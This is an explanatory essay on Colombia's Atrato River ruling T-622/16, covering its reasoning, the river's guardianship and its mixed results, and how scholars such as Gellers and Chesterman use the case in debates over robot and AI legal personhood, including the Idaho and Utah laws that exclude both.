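# The Atrato River ruling (T-622/16) and legal status for robots and AI

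## What did the court decide about the Atrato River, and why?

On 10 November 2016, the Constitutional Court of Colombia's *Judgment T-622/16 (The Atrato River Case)* (2016) recognised the Atrato River as a subject of rights (*sujeto de derechos*), meaning an entity that holds rights itself and is not merely an object that others have rights over. The river runs about 750 kilometres through north-western Colombia, from the Andes to the Caribbean. The judgment belongs to environmental and human rights law and does not concern machines. Writers on robot rights (the question of whether robots and other AI systems could or should hold moral or legal rights), including the political scientist Joshua C. Gellers, are interested in it because a high court gave rights to something that neither thinks nor feels. If a river can have rights without a mind, perhaps a robot can too. How far the ruling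 supports that idea depends on the court's reasons, and much of the judgment is about mercury, fish and the people who live on the riverbanks.

The doctrine of the rights of nature holds that rivers, forests and other ecosystems can have rights of their own. In *Los derechos de la naturaleza en Colombia a partir de la Sentencia*, Ramírez Cleves (2025) traces it to a 1972 book by the American legal scholar Christopher Stone. Ecuador wrote nature's rights into its constitution in 2008, and in 2011 an Ecuadorian provincial court enforced them for the Vilcabamba River after road builders had dumped rubble in it. Colombia's constitution of 1991 has no such clause, so the Colombian judges had to establish the river's rights by interpretation.

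### The dispute

Most of the Atrato's basin lies in Chocó, a department of about half a million people, of whom 87% are Afro-descendant and 10% Indigenous. Black communities and Indigenous peoples hold nearly all the land collectively. For centuries they farmed, fished, hunted and panned for gold. From the late 1990s illegal miners moved in with backhoes and suction dredges, which local people call "dragons". The machines tore up the riverbed, and the miners let the mercury they used to separate the gold run into water that people drank.

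The communities told the court, citing the Ombudsman's Office, that contaminated water had killed three children and poisoned 64 people in two Indigenous communities in 2013. They also said that the Embera-Katío people had reported the deaths of 34 children in 2014 from similar causes, and that logging waste and silt had closed all but one of the river's 18 navigable branches.

On 27 January 2015 Tierra Digna, a Colombian centre for social justice studies, filed an *acción de tutela* on behalf of several of the basin's community councils and an inter-ethnic forum. The tutela is a fast procedure for asking a judge to protect fundamental rights. According to the booklet *El río Atrato hoy ¡tiene derechos!*, there were 26 defendants, all of them state bodies. Tierra Digna argued that the authorities knew about the mining and had let it continue. Several ministries answered that the problem was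 another agency's responsibility.

The Administrative Tribunal of Cundinamarca refused the claim on procedural grounds in February of that year, and the Council of State did the same in April. They reasoned that the tutela protects fundamental rights, but a healthy environment is a collective right, so the communities should have used a popular action, the Colombian suit for collective interests.

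The Constitutional Court took the case for review and inspected the area in January 2016. It found dredges working among abandoned islands of sand on the Quito River, a tributary, and could hardly make out the original channel. It then rejected the lower courts' objection on two grounds. First, fundamental rights were at stake, because poisoned water damages people's health, and a community that can no longer live on its collective land loses its territory and culture. Second, popular actions had already failed to stop the mining. The court therefore accepted the case on the basis of people's rights, before the question of the river's own rights had come up.

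### From the constitution to the river

The court began from the "Ecological Constitution", its name for some thirty provisions of the 1991 constitution that protect the environment. It held that these provisions together make a healthy environment a principle that applies across the whole legal order, a right that anyone can claim in court, and a duty on the state and on private persons.

Why does nature deserve this protection? The court set out three views:

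- On the human-centred (anthropocentric) view, nature is a stock of resources, and people should protect it only as far as their own survival requires.
- On the life-centred (biocentric) view, as the court describes it, nature is still an object, but it belongs to future generations and to humanity at large as well as to the people who live there now. (Philosophers usually mean something stronger by "biocentric", namely that every living thing has value in itself.)
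- On the ecocentric view, ecosystems have value in themselves, apart from their use to people. Humans are one species among many and do not own the earth, and nature is a real subject of rights, which its representatives exercise for it.

The court found support for all three approaches in the constitution, so the text alone did not require the ecocentric conclusion. It also relied on its earlier case law, including a 2011 judgment that described nature as a subject with its own rights. In 2016, the judges applied this description to a particular river for the first time and attached orders to it.

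The court next turned to biocultural rights, which arguably matter more to its reasoning than ecocentrism does. These are the rights of ethnic communities to govern and care for the territories on which their ways of life depend. The category brings together rights to natural resources and to culture from six articles of the constitution, and the court was explicit that it creates no new ones. The premise is that a culture and its ecosystem sustain each other, so a state cannot save the fishing villages of the Atrato without saving the fish, and is unlikely to save the forest without the people who have looked after it.

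The court also invoked the precautionary principle, which says that when science is uncertain whether an activity does harm, the authorities should choose the course that avoids it. As far as the court knew, nobody had carried out a toxicological study in the region, and it refused to wait for one. It used the principle to prohibit mercury and other toxic substances in mining, legal or illegal, and to declare the river a subject of rights.

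The Climate Litigation Database's *Atrato River Decision T-622/16 of November 10, 2016*, a short case summary, presents the precautionary principle as the basis of the whole decision. That seems too strong, because the court cites other grounds for the declaration itself. The judges were also unsure only about how much damage mercury was doing to people and ecosystems, and expressed no doubt about what sort of thing a river is. An argument that robots should get rights as a precaution, because they might be conscious, involves uncertainty about what sort of thing a robot is.

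The declaration comes at the end of six numbered sections, 9.27 to 9.32.

1. Section 9.27 finds that the mining violates the right to water. It then shifts ground: nature deserves protection beyond its usefulness, because it is a "living entity composed of other multiple forms of life and cultural representations".
2. In 9.28 the court says that the basin is in such a bad state that judges must develop the law further, and it takes biocultural rights as the means.
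3. Section 9.29 adds that people depend on the natural world and not the other way round.
4. Section 9.30 asks for a legal instrument that does nature greater justice, on the view that humans are a part of nature and not its masters. The court remarks that respect for animal rights grew from the same view.
5. In 9.31 it concludes that justice must reach beyond humans. It also complains that official efforts in Chocó had been isolated and that state policy treated biodiversity mainly as a source of profit.
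6. Section 9.32 makes the declaration, on the basis of Colombia's environmental treaties, the Ecological Constitution and biocultural rights.

The court gave the river, along with its basin and tributaries, rights to protection, conservation, maintenance and restoration. It did not define each right in these sections, though it linked restoration to the fact that miners had already badly damaged the river. All four rights impose duties on others, which the court assigned to the state and the ethnic communities. It also ordered that one guardian from the government and one from the communities represent the river. Further orders required plans to clean up the basin, end illegal mining and restore local food production, as well as studies of mercury's effects on health.

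In its third formal order, the court declares that state bodies, by failing to act, seriously violated the rights of the basin's ethnic communities to life, health, water, food security, a healthy environment, culture and territory. The fourth order recognises the river as a holder of rights, as part of the remedy for that violation. The court never declared that anyone had breached the river's own rights.

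Llinás Restrepo (2020) reads the river's status as the product of a court rethinking what human rights contain. Gutiérrez Pisso, Caldón Palechor and colleagues (2024), in *Los ríos como sujetos de derechos*, see the ruling as opening a debate about an ecocentric law in which nature displaces humanity as the main thing the law protects. Many passages in sections 9.30 and 9.31 support the second reading, but the formal orders fit the first one better. Neither reading offers much support for extending the court's reasoning to robots. The court did not ask whether the river has a mind, so lacking one was evidently no bar to legal status, but its reasons were that nature is alive and that human cultures are closely connected to it.

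### Subject of rights and legal person

A legal person, in the broad sense, is any entity, human or not, that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. A company, for example, can own a warehouse, sign a lease and be sued over the rent. Colombia's Civil Code uses the term in a narrower sense that fits a company. The Ministerio de Ambiente y Desarrollo Sostenible's *Concepto Jurídico declaratoria recursos naturales sujetos de derechos* (2025), an opinion by the environment ministry's lawyers, quotes the code's definition of a legal person as a fictitious person that can exercise rights, take on civil obligations and have representatives in and out of court.

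The Atrato has four rights and representatives, but the Constitutional Court gave it no power to own property or make contracts and no obligations for which anyone could sue it. The court also did not analyse the concept of legal personality. The river is therefore a subject of rights, and a legal person in the broad sense that it holds rights, but it does not have a company's full powers.

Other countries went further within months. In March 2017, as part of a settlement with Māori tribes, New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person with all the corresponding rights, powers, duties and liabilities. Ramírez Cleves points out, however, that the river still does not own its water. In the same month, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges a legal person with the rights and duties of a human being. The officials the court had chosen as guardians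 appealed, and India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling.

The Colombian category also has no statutory basis. According to the Ministerio de Ambiente y Desarrollo Sostenible, the code recognises only natural and legal persons as subjects of rights, and no constitutional, statutory or regulatory rule makes nature one or sets out what would follow if it were. In a non-binding opinion, the ministry's lawyers describe the status as a device that judges use to guarantee the right to a healthy environment. This view plays down the status, but it comes from the ministry that the president chose to represent the Atrato.

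### What the ruling binds

A three-judge panel of the Constitutional Court, the Sixth Review Chamber, decided the case rather than the full court. The judges gave the ruling what Colombian lawyers call *inter communis* effects, which extend its protection to ethnic communities of Chocó in the same factual and legal position as the claimants, even if they never went to court. The judges called these effects exceptional. They do not extend the ruling to other rivers or other kinds of entity, and the judgment does not bind courts outside Colombia.

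People who call the Atrato case a "precedent" for robots can mean several things. A *binding precedent* is an earlier decision that a later court must follow in a similar case. *Persuasive authority* is a decision that a court may follow if it finds the reasoning good, but is free to ignore. An *analogy* is an argument from similarity, which anyone can make and which has no legal authority of its own. Its strength depends on how similar the cases are in ways that relate to the reasons for the court's decision.

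Persuasive authority has influenced the law on rivers and forests. The human rights organisation DPLF (2025) describes the rights of nature as emerging in Europe under the influence of precedents from the global South, especially Latin America. Its European example is the Mar Menor, a Spanish lagoon that received legal personality by statute in 2022 after a popular petition. For robots, the Atrato ruling offers an analogy, but nothing in it would require even a Colombian judge to decide a robot's case one way or the other.

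### Later rulings in Colombia

Colombian judges soon applied the Atrato reasoning in other rulings. The best known is the Supreme Court of Justice's decision of 5 April 2018 on the Amazon. Twenty-five young people had brought a tutela as members of a future generation, arguing that deforestation threatened their rights to life, health, food and water. Annual forest loss in the Colombian Amazon had risen from 56,952 hectares in 2015 to 70,074 in 2016. The court declared the Colombian Amazon a subject of rights and ordered the president and other authorities to draw up a plan to protect it.

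Lower courts did the same for the Pisba páramo, a high Andean moorland, and for several rivers, including the Cauca, the Magdalena, the Otún and the Pance. In 2020 the Supreme Court added Los Nevados national park. Following the Atrato judgment closely, it reasoned that nature is a subject of rights because it is a living entity made up of many beings.

The Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the tribunal that deals with crimes from Colombia's armed conflict, recognised the Cauca River as a victim of the conflict in July 2023, the Magdalena River in May 2025 and the territory of Montes de María in December 2025. Victim status differs from the status the Atrato received because it gives a river or territory a place in criminal proceedings about past harm.

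Courts have issued more of these rulings, but the Ministerio de Ambiente y Desarrollo Sostenible found in 2025 that judges do not agree on the scope or effects of the status, and that each declaration needs its own analysis. For example, a lawyer who wants to know what the Otún River is entitled to has to read the Otún judgment, because the Atrato judgment does not determine it.

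## How does the river's guardianship work, and what has it achieved?

A river cannot appear in court or object to a mining permit, so its rights are of little use unless a person or body represents it and acts for its benefit. In its fourth order, the Constitutional Court of Colombia gave this task jointly to the national government and the ethnic communities of the basin. It called their representatives the river's guardians.

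The government's guardian is a delegate from an institution the president selects; the court suggested the environment ministry. The communities' guardian is a member of the communities that brought the case. Each side had one month from notification of the ruling to choose. Within three months the two guardians had to form a commission of themselves and an advisory team. The court wanted the team to include the Humboldt Institute, which researches Colombia's biodiversity, and the conservation organisation WWF Colombia, because they had developed a project to protect another river, the Bita. Universities, public bodies and community groups could also join.

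In the fourth order, which is only a few paragraphs long, the court did not list the guardians' powers, set their pay or term of office, or provide a way to resolve disagreements between the two.

### Monitoring

In its ninth order, the court told three oversight bodies to follow up on the ruling: the Procuraduría, the Ombudsman's Office and the Comptroller General's office. The Procuraduría, which supervises public officials and can discipline them, leads the work. (The English translation of the judgment calls it the Attorney General's office, but a different body, the Fiscalía, prosecutes crimes.) The Procuraduría had three months to convene a panel of experts. The experts help set timelines, goals and indicators with the communities' participation, and may also advise the guardians.

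The three bodies must report every six months to the Constitutional Court and the Administrative Tribunal of Cundinamarca. The tribunal refused the communities' claim in 2015 and now supervises a ruling that went against that decision.

The first follow-up report, the Procuraduría General's *Seguimiento a la Sentencia T-622 de 2016* (2017), went to the judges in December 2017. The fifth, from the joint follow-up committee (Comité de Seguimiento, 2020), includes the community guardians' own account of progress as an annex. The committee can investigate complaints and make recommendations, but officials can be punished only through disciplinary proceedings or a judge's finding of contempt.

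### Who the guardians are

A presidential decree of July 2017 named the environment ministry as the government's guardian. The communities departed from the court's design by setting up a collegiate body of 14 guardians, with one man and one woman from each of seven ethnic, territorial and social organisations in the region. According to the Rafto Foundation's *The Collegiate Body of Guardians of the Atrato River* (2026), they thought that one person could not represent all the different peoples along the river. The Rafto Foundation, a Norwegian human rights organisation, gave this body its annual prize in 2026, so its account is admiring.

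Black communities on the Atrato have organised since the 1980s, long before the guardianship began. Their campaigns helped to win Law 70 of 1993, under which they hold collective title to their land. The guardians therefore started with community support and long experience of negotiating with officials.

The guardians started with little money. The court ordered the government to budget every year for everything the ruling requires, but it set no salary for the guardians, and the Rafto Foundation describes their resources as minimal.

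The guardians can legally speak for the river in dealings with the state, and the court required the authorities to draw up the main plans together with the communities. The guardians can also report failures to the follow-up committee, which passes its findings to the courts. *Implementing Nature's Rights in Colombia* (Richardson and Bustos, 2023) reports that the committee has insisted that the authorities give the guardians influence over all decisions under the ruling. The committee has also begun to treat the river as a victim, which could allow restitution from major offenders through the criminal courts.

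The court gave the guardians no power to cancel a mining title, fine a polluter or send in the police. Those powers remain with state agencies, several of which were defendants in the case.

### The state as wrongdoer and guardian

In its third order, the court found the environment ministry, among other bodies, responsible for violating the communities' rights. Under the fourth order the ministry represents the river, and under the fifth it has to help clean the river up. Rama Judicial's *Auto de verificación de cumplimiento No. 004* (2020), a court order from December of that year, lists the ministry as the defendant in its heading. In the same order, the judge sets out to check the ministry's work as the river's legal representative.

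A practical argument for this arrangement is that the ministry (Minambiente) has staff, a budget and access to the rest of the government, which a village council in Chocó lacks. But the ministry also has an obvious interest in a favourable account of its own work. It publishes regular progress reports, and on the cover of the *Noveno informe de avance cumplimiento de la sentencia T-622 de 2016* (2022) it calls itself the legal representative of the river's rights. It therefore uses the same document to report on its own compliance as a defendant and on the river as its guardian.

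The Comptroller General's office (Contraloría General de la República) provides an outside check. Its *Informe auditoría de cumplimiento* (2019) covered the ministry, the national licensing agency, two regional environmental authorities and two research institutes. The office later audited compliance again (Contraloría General de la República, 2022). The auditors concluded that the ministry had not led or coordinated the action plan for the ruling.

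In its improvement plan, Minambiente (2022) recorded this criticism and undertook to track the other state bodies and issue alerts about their progress. It also noted that it runs the clean-up plan, while the defence ministry runs a separate plan for illegal mining and the agriculture ministry runs another for food production. This partly explains the weak coordination, because Minambiente can send the defence ministry an alert but cannot order soldiers to stay in the river basin.

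### Deadlines

The deadlines ran from notification of the ruling, which the court published in May 2017. The authorities missed several by a wide margin.

| What the court ordered | Deadline | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A government guardian | 1 month | The president named the environment ministry in July 2017 |
| A commission of guardians | 3 months | The ministry created it in 2018 |
| Studies of mercury and its effects on health | Start within 3 months, finish within 9 | The state science agency awarded $3 million in early 2019 to begin them |
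| A plan to end illegal mining | 6 months | The defence ministry runs a plan, but the mining continues |
| A plan to restore local food production | 6 months | The agriculture ministry runs a plan |
| A plan to clean up the basin | 1 year | United Nations human rights staff were still commenting on it in February 2020 |

The delay is clearest in the health studies, which were due by early 2018. Researchers received the money to start them about a year later.

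### What did not improve

Richardson and Bustos offer detailed evidence on the first years after the ruling. They studied official documents and hearing records, and interviewed lawyers, judges and other officials. They tried but failed to reach the plaintiff communities, so they can better judge whether the authorities complied than how life on the river changed. Most of their material on the Atrato dates from 2018 to early 2020. Bustos was one of the young plaintiffs in the Amazon case.

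They found low compliance overall. Early on, the security forces raided mining sites, destroyed equipment and left. Armed groups linked to the mining used the forces' absence to take revenge on residents who had opposed it. Some community leaders were murdered, and many remained under threat. The state gave some of them mobile phones and bulletproof vests, but parts of the basin have no signal, and a heavy vest can drown someone who falls out of a boat.

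Dredges kept working openly on the Quito River. According to the defence authorities, the mayor of Quibdó, the capital of Chocó, had given two of them permission, although the environment ministry had prohibited all mining machinery there. Miners repaired other dredges that the authorities had counted as eradicated. In 2011, before the ruling, 99.2% of the 527 registered mining units in Chocó already had no mining title.

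The state was also creating new pressure. The follow-up committee complained that the mining ministry and the licensing authority were still granting problematic concessions, and that every authority had failed to include the guardians. In late 2018 it warned of disciplinary action, and some of its experts suggested contempt proceedings. Richardson and Bustos knew of no penalties by March 2020. A lawyer for Tierra Digna, the group that had brought the case, told them that institutions would start treating the ruling as a joke. Tierra Digna broke up in 2020 after internal disputes, and former members founded a new centre, Siembra, which still gives the communities legal help.

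Mercury is harder to assess, because the court had to order a baseline of environmental indicators before anyone could measure a change. The court cited 60 parts per million of mercury in water that people in the basin used, according to *The Atrato River Was Given Rights*, Meira's ten-year review for the Earth Law Center, which campaigns for the rights of nature. Taken literally, that figure is about 60 milligrams per litre, or ten thousand times the World Health Organization's guideline for inorganic mercury in drinking water. It may well reflect a mistake about the unit or about what the researchers had sampled, so it would be a poor baseline.

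Meira also cites two more recent studies by Córdoba-Tovar and colleagues. They found mercury in riverbed sediment at levels that pose a moderate to high ecological risk, especially near illegal gold mines (2023). They also found that mercury was accumulating widely in fish (2025), which matters to people who live on what they catch. These findings are good evidence that the contamination persists, but we can't tell from them whether it would have been worse without the ruling.

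### What improved

The clearest gains are in the community guardians' access to government. By 2019, observers had noticed better communication between the guardians and the environment ministry. The ministry's March 2022 report lists the guardians' collegiate body first among its contributors, ahead of the other ministries. The ministry continued to publish progress reports until at least December 2025.

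The communities also gained legal standing and a set of plans they can hold officials to. The plan to restore the river runs for 20 years, so it should outlast several governments. Other residents of Chocó have asked for the same status for the San Juan and Baudó rivers, which suggests that people who have seen the Atrato ruling up close think it is worth having.

According to Richardson and Bustos, low compliance, a lack of dedicated funding, armed conflict, illegal mining and the resulting harm have all persisted since 2016. The changes they identify include a stronger voice for the guardians and new ways to hold the government to account, all of which they describe as increased *potential* for future action.

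### The position in late 2026

Ten years after the ruling, the guardians still monitor mining sites, teach communities about pollution and their rights, and press the authorities to act. The work is dangerous. According to the Rafto Foundation, the campaign group Global Witness counted 48 environmental activists killed in Colombia in 2024, more than in any other country.

The mining also continues to drive people from their homes, which the court had ordered the authorities to prevent. Mongabay Latam's *Desplazados por las dragas en Colombia* (December 2026) described a silent exodus from dredging areas in Chocó and in Nariño, further south. One displaced person asked what use there was in reporting the miners with an armed man standing behind them. Chocó has other mined rivers, so this evidence concerns the region and not necessarily the Atrato basin.

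Abelardo de la Espriella narrowly won Colombia's presidential election in June 2026 after promising more oil and gas production, a smaller state and a harder line on security. Meira fears that his government will weaken the environmental agencies, favour extractive industries and treat the armed conflict separately from the damage to the river. Meira infers this from campaign promises and so far reports no measure against the guardianship itself. But the new president controls the ministry that represents the river and most of the money that the ruling depends on.

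### Did the ruling fail?

If the aim was a clean river without illegal mining, the ruling has failed so far. Richardson and Bustos conclude that it exists "more on paper than in practice". *Cooptación del enfoque biocultural y de los derechos bioculturales* (2026) argues that the process of complying with the ruling has co-opted the biocultural approach on which the court relied. If so, compliance reports could improve without the communities gaining more control over their territory.

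Meira replies that a court victory can begin a transformation but cannot complete it. On this view, the ruling gave the communities lasting leverage through a recognised role, a public record of broken deadlines and two courts that can still act. But officials have less reason to fear a court that never penalises them, which weakens that leverage.

The guardianship is the main thing that the river's own legal status added to the ruling. The court could have ordered the clean-up, the health studies and the monitoring without giving the river any rights, since it had already found that the state had violated people's rights.

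The Amazon forest has the same legal status as the river, but the Supreme Court left the authorities to interpret and carry out its orders. Security forces then arrested small farmers and destroyed their property in the name of protecting the forest, and the Procuraduría condemned the arrests as illegal. Richardson and Bustos regard the Atrato model as more promising, partly because the Constitutional Court and the follow-up committee treat the communities as equals in decisions about the river. Small-scale gold panners on the Atrato have representatives who can object before security forces act. The comparison offers some evidence that guardians help prevent such abuses, but two cases from very different regions cannot prove it.

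## How has the ruling been used in arguments about robot rights?

*Rights for Robots* (2021), by Joshua C. Gellers, has the fullest treatment of the Atrato ruling in the debate over robot rights. Gellers asks under what conditions some robots might be eligible for moral or legal rights. Philosophers often approach the question through a robot's properties, such as whether it is conscious, can suffer or can reason. Gellers doesn't expect them to settle this, because nobody agrees on which properties matter or how to detect them. Courts gave rivers rights without resolving these questions, so he examines the grounds the judges relied on and whether a robot could qualify on the same grounds.

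### Four cases

Besides the Atrato judgment, Gellers examines the 2011 Ecuadorian decision on the Vilcabamba River, known as *Wheeler*, and two 2017 decisions by the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand. One Indian case concerned the Ganges and its tributary the Yamuna. The other grew out of an earlier complaint about pollution of the Ganges, and the petitioner later asked the court to extend legal personhood to Himalayan glaciers and other natural features. Gellers finds an ecocentric outlook in all four decisions, though they differ in other ways.

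| Case | What prompted the complaint | What the judges relied on | Which nonhuman entities they considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vilcabamba River | A specific project that harmed nature and people | Domestic law and Indigenous ideas | Natural ones |
| Atrato River | A specific project that harmed nature and people | Domestic law and Indigenous ideas | Natural ones |
| Ganges and Yamuna | General environmental decline that harmed nature and human values | Domestic law and religious beliefs | Any kind |
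| Glaciers | General environmental decline that harmed nature and human values | Domestic, foreign and international law, and religious beliefs | Any kind |

The Atrato entry is slightly imprecise. The communities complained about widespread illegal mining and logging rather than a single project. "Domestic law" is also too narrow, because Gellers's own discussion lists five international instruments on Indigenous peoples, biodiversity and cultural heritage that the Colombian court used.

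He draws three lessons from the Atrato case. First, a court may take up a complaint because of harm to people, not necessarily because of a violation of nature's own rights. Second, nature's rights in Colombia have several legal sources: earlier judgments, the environmental and cultural parts of the constitution, treaties and biocultural rights. Third, the court was willing to read the constitution in an ecocentric way, with the rights of nature and of ethnic communities supporting each other.

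Gellers suspects that a violation of nature's rights may not lead to legal action until people suffer too. The formal orders support him, since the court found violations of the communities' rights but none of the river's. If a robot had rights of this kind, a court might not consider its mistreatment until a person was also harmed.

Gellers also writes that the court, by taking Indigenous worldviews seriously, "left space" for culturally significant entities of any material. He thinks this could conceivably support a wider idea of the environment that includes built things, though he concedes that the court never said so explicitly. The case for treating the Atrato judgment as a precedent for robot rights depends heavily on this one hedged remark.

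One argument for extending the ruling to robots is based on kinship. Some Indigenous traditions count nonliving things as relatives, and Gellers cites 2018 work by Lewis and colleagues that extends this "circle of relationships" to robot dogs and AI. If a community regarded a machine as kin, a court that respected its worldview would have to take the claim seriously. But someone would first have to bring such a claim, and nobody did in the Atrato case, where the communities went to court to get rid of backhoes and dredges.

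### The Indian rulings

The High Court of Uttarakhand went much further than the Colombian court. In the Ganges case it reasoned that the rivers are sacred to Hindus, that they sustain the communities along their banks, and that the concept of a "juristic person" can develop as society's needs change. Indian courts had already treated religious idols as legal persons, and the High Court concluded that the law could extend this status to "any entity", including objects. In the glaciers case it also recognised mountains, lakes, forests, meadows and the air as legal persons, and held that polluting them is legally equivalent to harming a person.

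Gellers concludes that the Latin American cases offer grounds for making natural entities legal persons, while the Indian cases "unequivocally" support doing the same for artefacts such as intelligent machines, if society needs it. On this reading, the Atrato judgment does not support legal personhood for robots. Gellers calls his assessment tentative because four cases are too few to generalise from.

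The river cases that do appear in arguments about robot rights are legally uncertain. On 7 July 2017, India's Supreme Court issued a two-sentence order in *The State of Uttarakhand & Ors. versus Mohd. Salim & Ors* that gave notice of the appeal and suspended the High Court's Ganges ruling in the meantime. The court gave no reasons and did not decide whether a river can be a person. Gellers states in an endnote that the court overturned the ruling, and the Eco Jurisprudence Monitor gives the same account. Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, correctly reported a stay, along with the state government's objection that flood victims could sue the rivers' guardians.

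A stay weakens Gellers's argument less than a reversal would, because the Supreme Court did not reject the High Court's reasoning. But nobody can enforce a suspended ruling, and a lawyer for a robot would gain little by citing one. The stay names only the Ganges judgment, but it also weakens the glaciers ruling, which the same two High Court judges based on that judgment. Oddly, Gellers relies heavily on the Ganges case while believing that the Supreme Court had overturned it.

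The idols are better evidence for his argument because they show that a made object can be a legal person. The stay does not affect this point, since Indian courts recognised idols as legal persons before the river cases. However, the High Court explained this status by "the needs and faith of society", so it depends on what the idol means to people, and a robot would need a comparable place in human life.

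### From rivers to robots

In his final chapter, Gellers goes through the usual grounds for rights one at a time. Some are properties of the entity itself, such as consciousness, intelligence and dignity. Others concern how people relate to it, such as kinship, society's needs and anthropomorphism, the human tendency to see human traits in other things. He finds that none of them is enough alone, and combines them in what he calls a multi-spectral framework. It has four kinds of personhood, each with its own criteria:

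- *Psychological personhood* depends on mentality, which covers consciousness, intentionality and sentience.
- *Moral personhood* depends on autonomy, which covers intelligence, rationality, responsibility and will.
- *Relational personhood* depends on how far the entity is part of a social and ecological setting, what it is made of and how it appears to others.
- *Legal personhood* depends on the capacity to hold rights and burdens, and on utility, meaning the practical reasons for granting the status.

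None of the criteria has a minimum score, and the importance of each varies with the context. The river cases are most relevant to the utility criterion, because in them judges created legal persons to deal with a practical problem.

Gellers illustrates the framework with Fi-Do, an imaginary robot dog that belongs to an elderly woman with failing sight. A burglar steals its charging station, and Fi-Do runs out of power. Gellers considers how attached the woman is to the robot, how it depends on others for power, and what her society believes about dogs and technology. He also asks whether making Fi-Do a legal person for the purpose of filing a claim would deter burglars or encourage people to treat robots and live animals more humanely. If so, that would support legal personhood, and legislators or judges could set out specific rights.

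The example relies heavily on utility. Apart from kinder treatment of robots, the benefits go to elderly owners and live animals, and the police could already charge the burglar with stealing the woman's property. The framework sets no thresholds, so two judges could apply it carefully to Fi-Do and reach opposite answers. Gellers describes his criteria as a menu, not an equation, and intends this flexibility, but it makes the framework hard to use as a legal test.

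Gellers also argues that reasoning about nature should apply to manufactured things because there is no real line between the natural and the artificial. Humans are part of nature, he argues, so it is arbitrary to place what they make outside it. They have also changed the planet so much that a purely natural environment no longer exists. He quotes the philosopher Steven Vogel, who calls the distinction "ontologically meaningless", which means that it does not separate two kinds of being. If that is right, a robot is as much a part of the environment as a river is, and an ethic that protects the environment can include it.

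Gellers notes in his own comparison that none of the four courts redefined nature to include the built environment, so the step from rivers to robots is his philosophical argument rather than law. He also acknowledges the limits of the case law, calling its reasoning "reactive, eclectic, and context-specific" and "hardly a portable recipe" even for fighting environmental destruction in other countries. He leaves open whether judges would use a similar approach for technological beings, where the need is arguably less urgent.

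### Made and owned

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects extending the argument for nature's rights to machines. In a 2018 article that Gellers quotes, she holds that artefacts are "discontinuous from nature". *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima, Kim and colleagues, 2020) summarises her practical objection that giving legal or moral status to tools would shift attention away from people. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, the law professor Simon Chesterman (2026) draws on work by Bryson and two co-authors to make a related point about liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for the damage it causes, even if the car owned nothing and could not pay. Chesterman also cites Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale among the scholars who oppose AI personhood at present. Their 2024 paper sets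 out to debunk robot rights on metaphysical, ethical and legal grounds.

Gellers can answer the claim that artefacts are a separate kind of thing by pointing to philosophers who treat artificiality as a matter of degree, depending on an object's materials and how much human effort went into it. A dammed and straightened river would then be partly an artefact. David Gunkel, a philosopher of technology who wrote *Robot Rights* (2018), offers a different reply. According to Gellers, Gunkel and others hold that the encounter with another being comes before the question of its properties. If they are right, the fact that someone built a robot cannot settle in advance what people owe it.

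These are decent replies to the claim that a robot is the wrong kind of thing to have rights, but they do much less to answer the worry about ownership. The Atrato has no manufacturer, and no mining company could use the river's legal status to avoid paying for mercury pollution. A company designs a commercial robot's behaviour, can usually change it, and may profit if the robot is blamed for an accident. That difference remains even if there is no real distinction between nature and artefact.

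Being made and owned can't rule out legal personhood altogether, because people make and own companies, and the law treats companies as persons. Chesterman answers that companies are groups of humans and that people can ultimately trace their decisions to someone, while even an AI system's makers may not understand its actions. The ownership objection is therefore strongest as a warning about liability. It is weaker against a status like the Atrato's, which consists of protections, with no debts that a manufacturer could shift onto the robot.

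### Other writers, other rivers

Many arguments of this type don't mention the Atrato. Chesterman's examples are the Whanganui in New Zealand, the Ganges (without mentioning that the ruling was stayed) and Ecuador's ecosystem. Lima and colleagues use the Whanganui and Ecuador's constitution. The Whanganui is probably a more convenient example than the Atrato because it has duties and liabilities as well as rights, which is closer to what proposals for "electronic persons" involve. Gellers's close reading of the Atrato judgment is unusual, and the case is not a standard authority in writing on AI.

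In a draft book chapter from January 2026, Chesterman separates two reasons for making something a legal person. One is instrumental, that it is useful, as with companies, and the other is inherent, that the entity deserves it. In his view, river personhood combines the two, because it is a legal fiction that people use to protect something valuable in itself. He thinks the same logic could apply to social robots, which people design to evoke feelings. A law against wantonly destroying them might protect human sensibilities, much as he thinks animal cruelty laws do, without assuming that the robots have any welfare of their own.

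He would not take the analogy further today. He argues that most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. He recommends "guardianship today, openness tomorrow". By guardianship he means that AI systems remain tools and property, while their makers and users answer for any harm the systems do. The Atrato's guardians, by contrast, represent the river against those who harm it.

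A study by Lima and colleagues offers some evidence on whether mentioning entities like rivers persuades people to support robot rights. The researchers asked 1,270 online participants about 11 possible rights for future autonomous AI and robots, and participants at first rejected all but protection from cruel treatment. After they read short corrective messages, support for all ten rejected rights rose significantly. The most effective message gave examples of nonhuman entities that already have legal rights. The paper's examples include companies and governments as well as the Whanganui River, so the result does not isolate the effect of rivers. Most of the ten rights remained unpopular, though some messages moved participants towards a neutral position on freedom of speech and copyright.

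In *The Rights Monster*, a working paper published in November 2026, Hoel and Aguirre argue against AI personhood. They say that human-like rights require a consciousness that can ground personhood, and that current neural networks are unlikely to have that kind of consciousness. The Atrato River's rights to protection and restoration are not human-like, so the ruling is not a counterexample to their argument.

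### Laws that exclude both

Idaho and Utah deny legal personhood to both rivers and AI. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes how Idaho representative Tammy Nichols warned colleagues in 2022 about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The legislature passed a ban that year as House Bill 720 (2022). The Idaho Code's section on *Personhood Status* (2022) denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects" but preserves the status of companies and other bodies that Idaho already recognised.

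Since 1 May 2024, the Utah Code's chapter on *Legal Personhood* (2024) has forbidden courts, the legislature and local lawmakers to grant or recognise legal personhood in 11 categories, which start with AI and include bodies of water, land, plants and weather. The ban covers both man-made and natural bodies of water, so here Utah disregards the distinction between natural and artificial that Gellers wants to abandon. According to Inside Climate News's *Utah Legislature Takes Aim at Rights of Nature Movement*, lawmakers voted on the bill while activists were campaigning for the Great Salt Lake's right to exist. The dispute over the lake thus helped to produce a ban that also covers AI.

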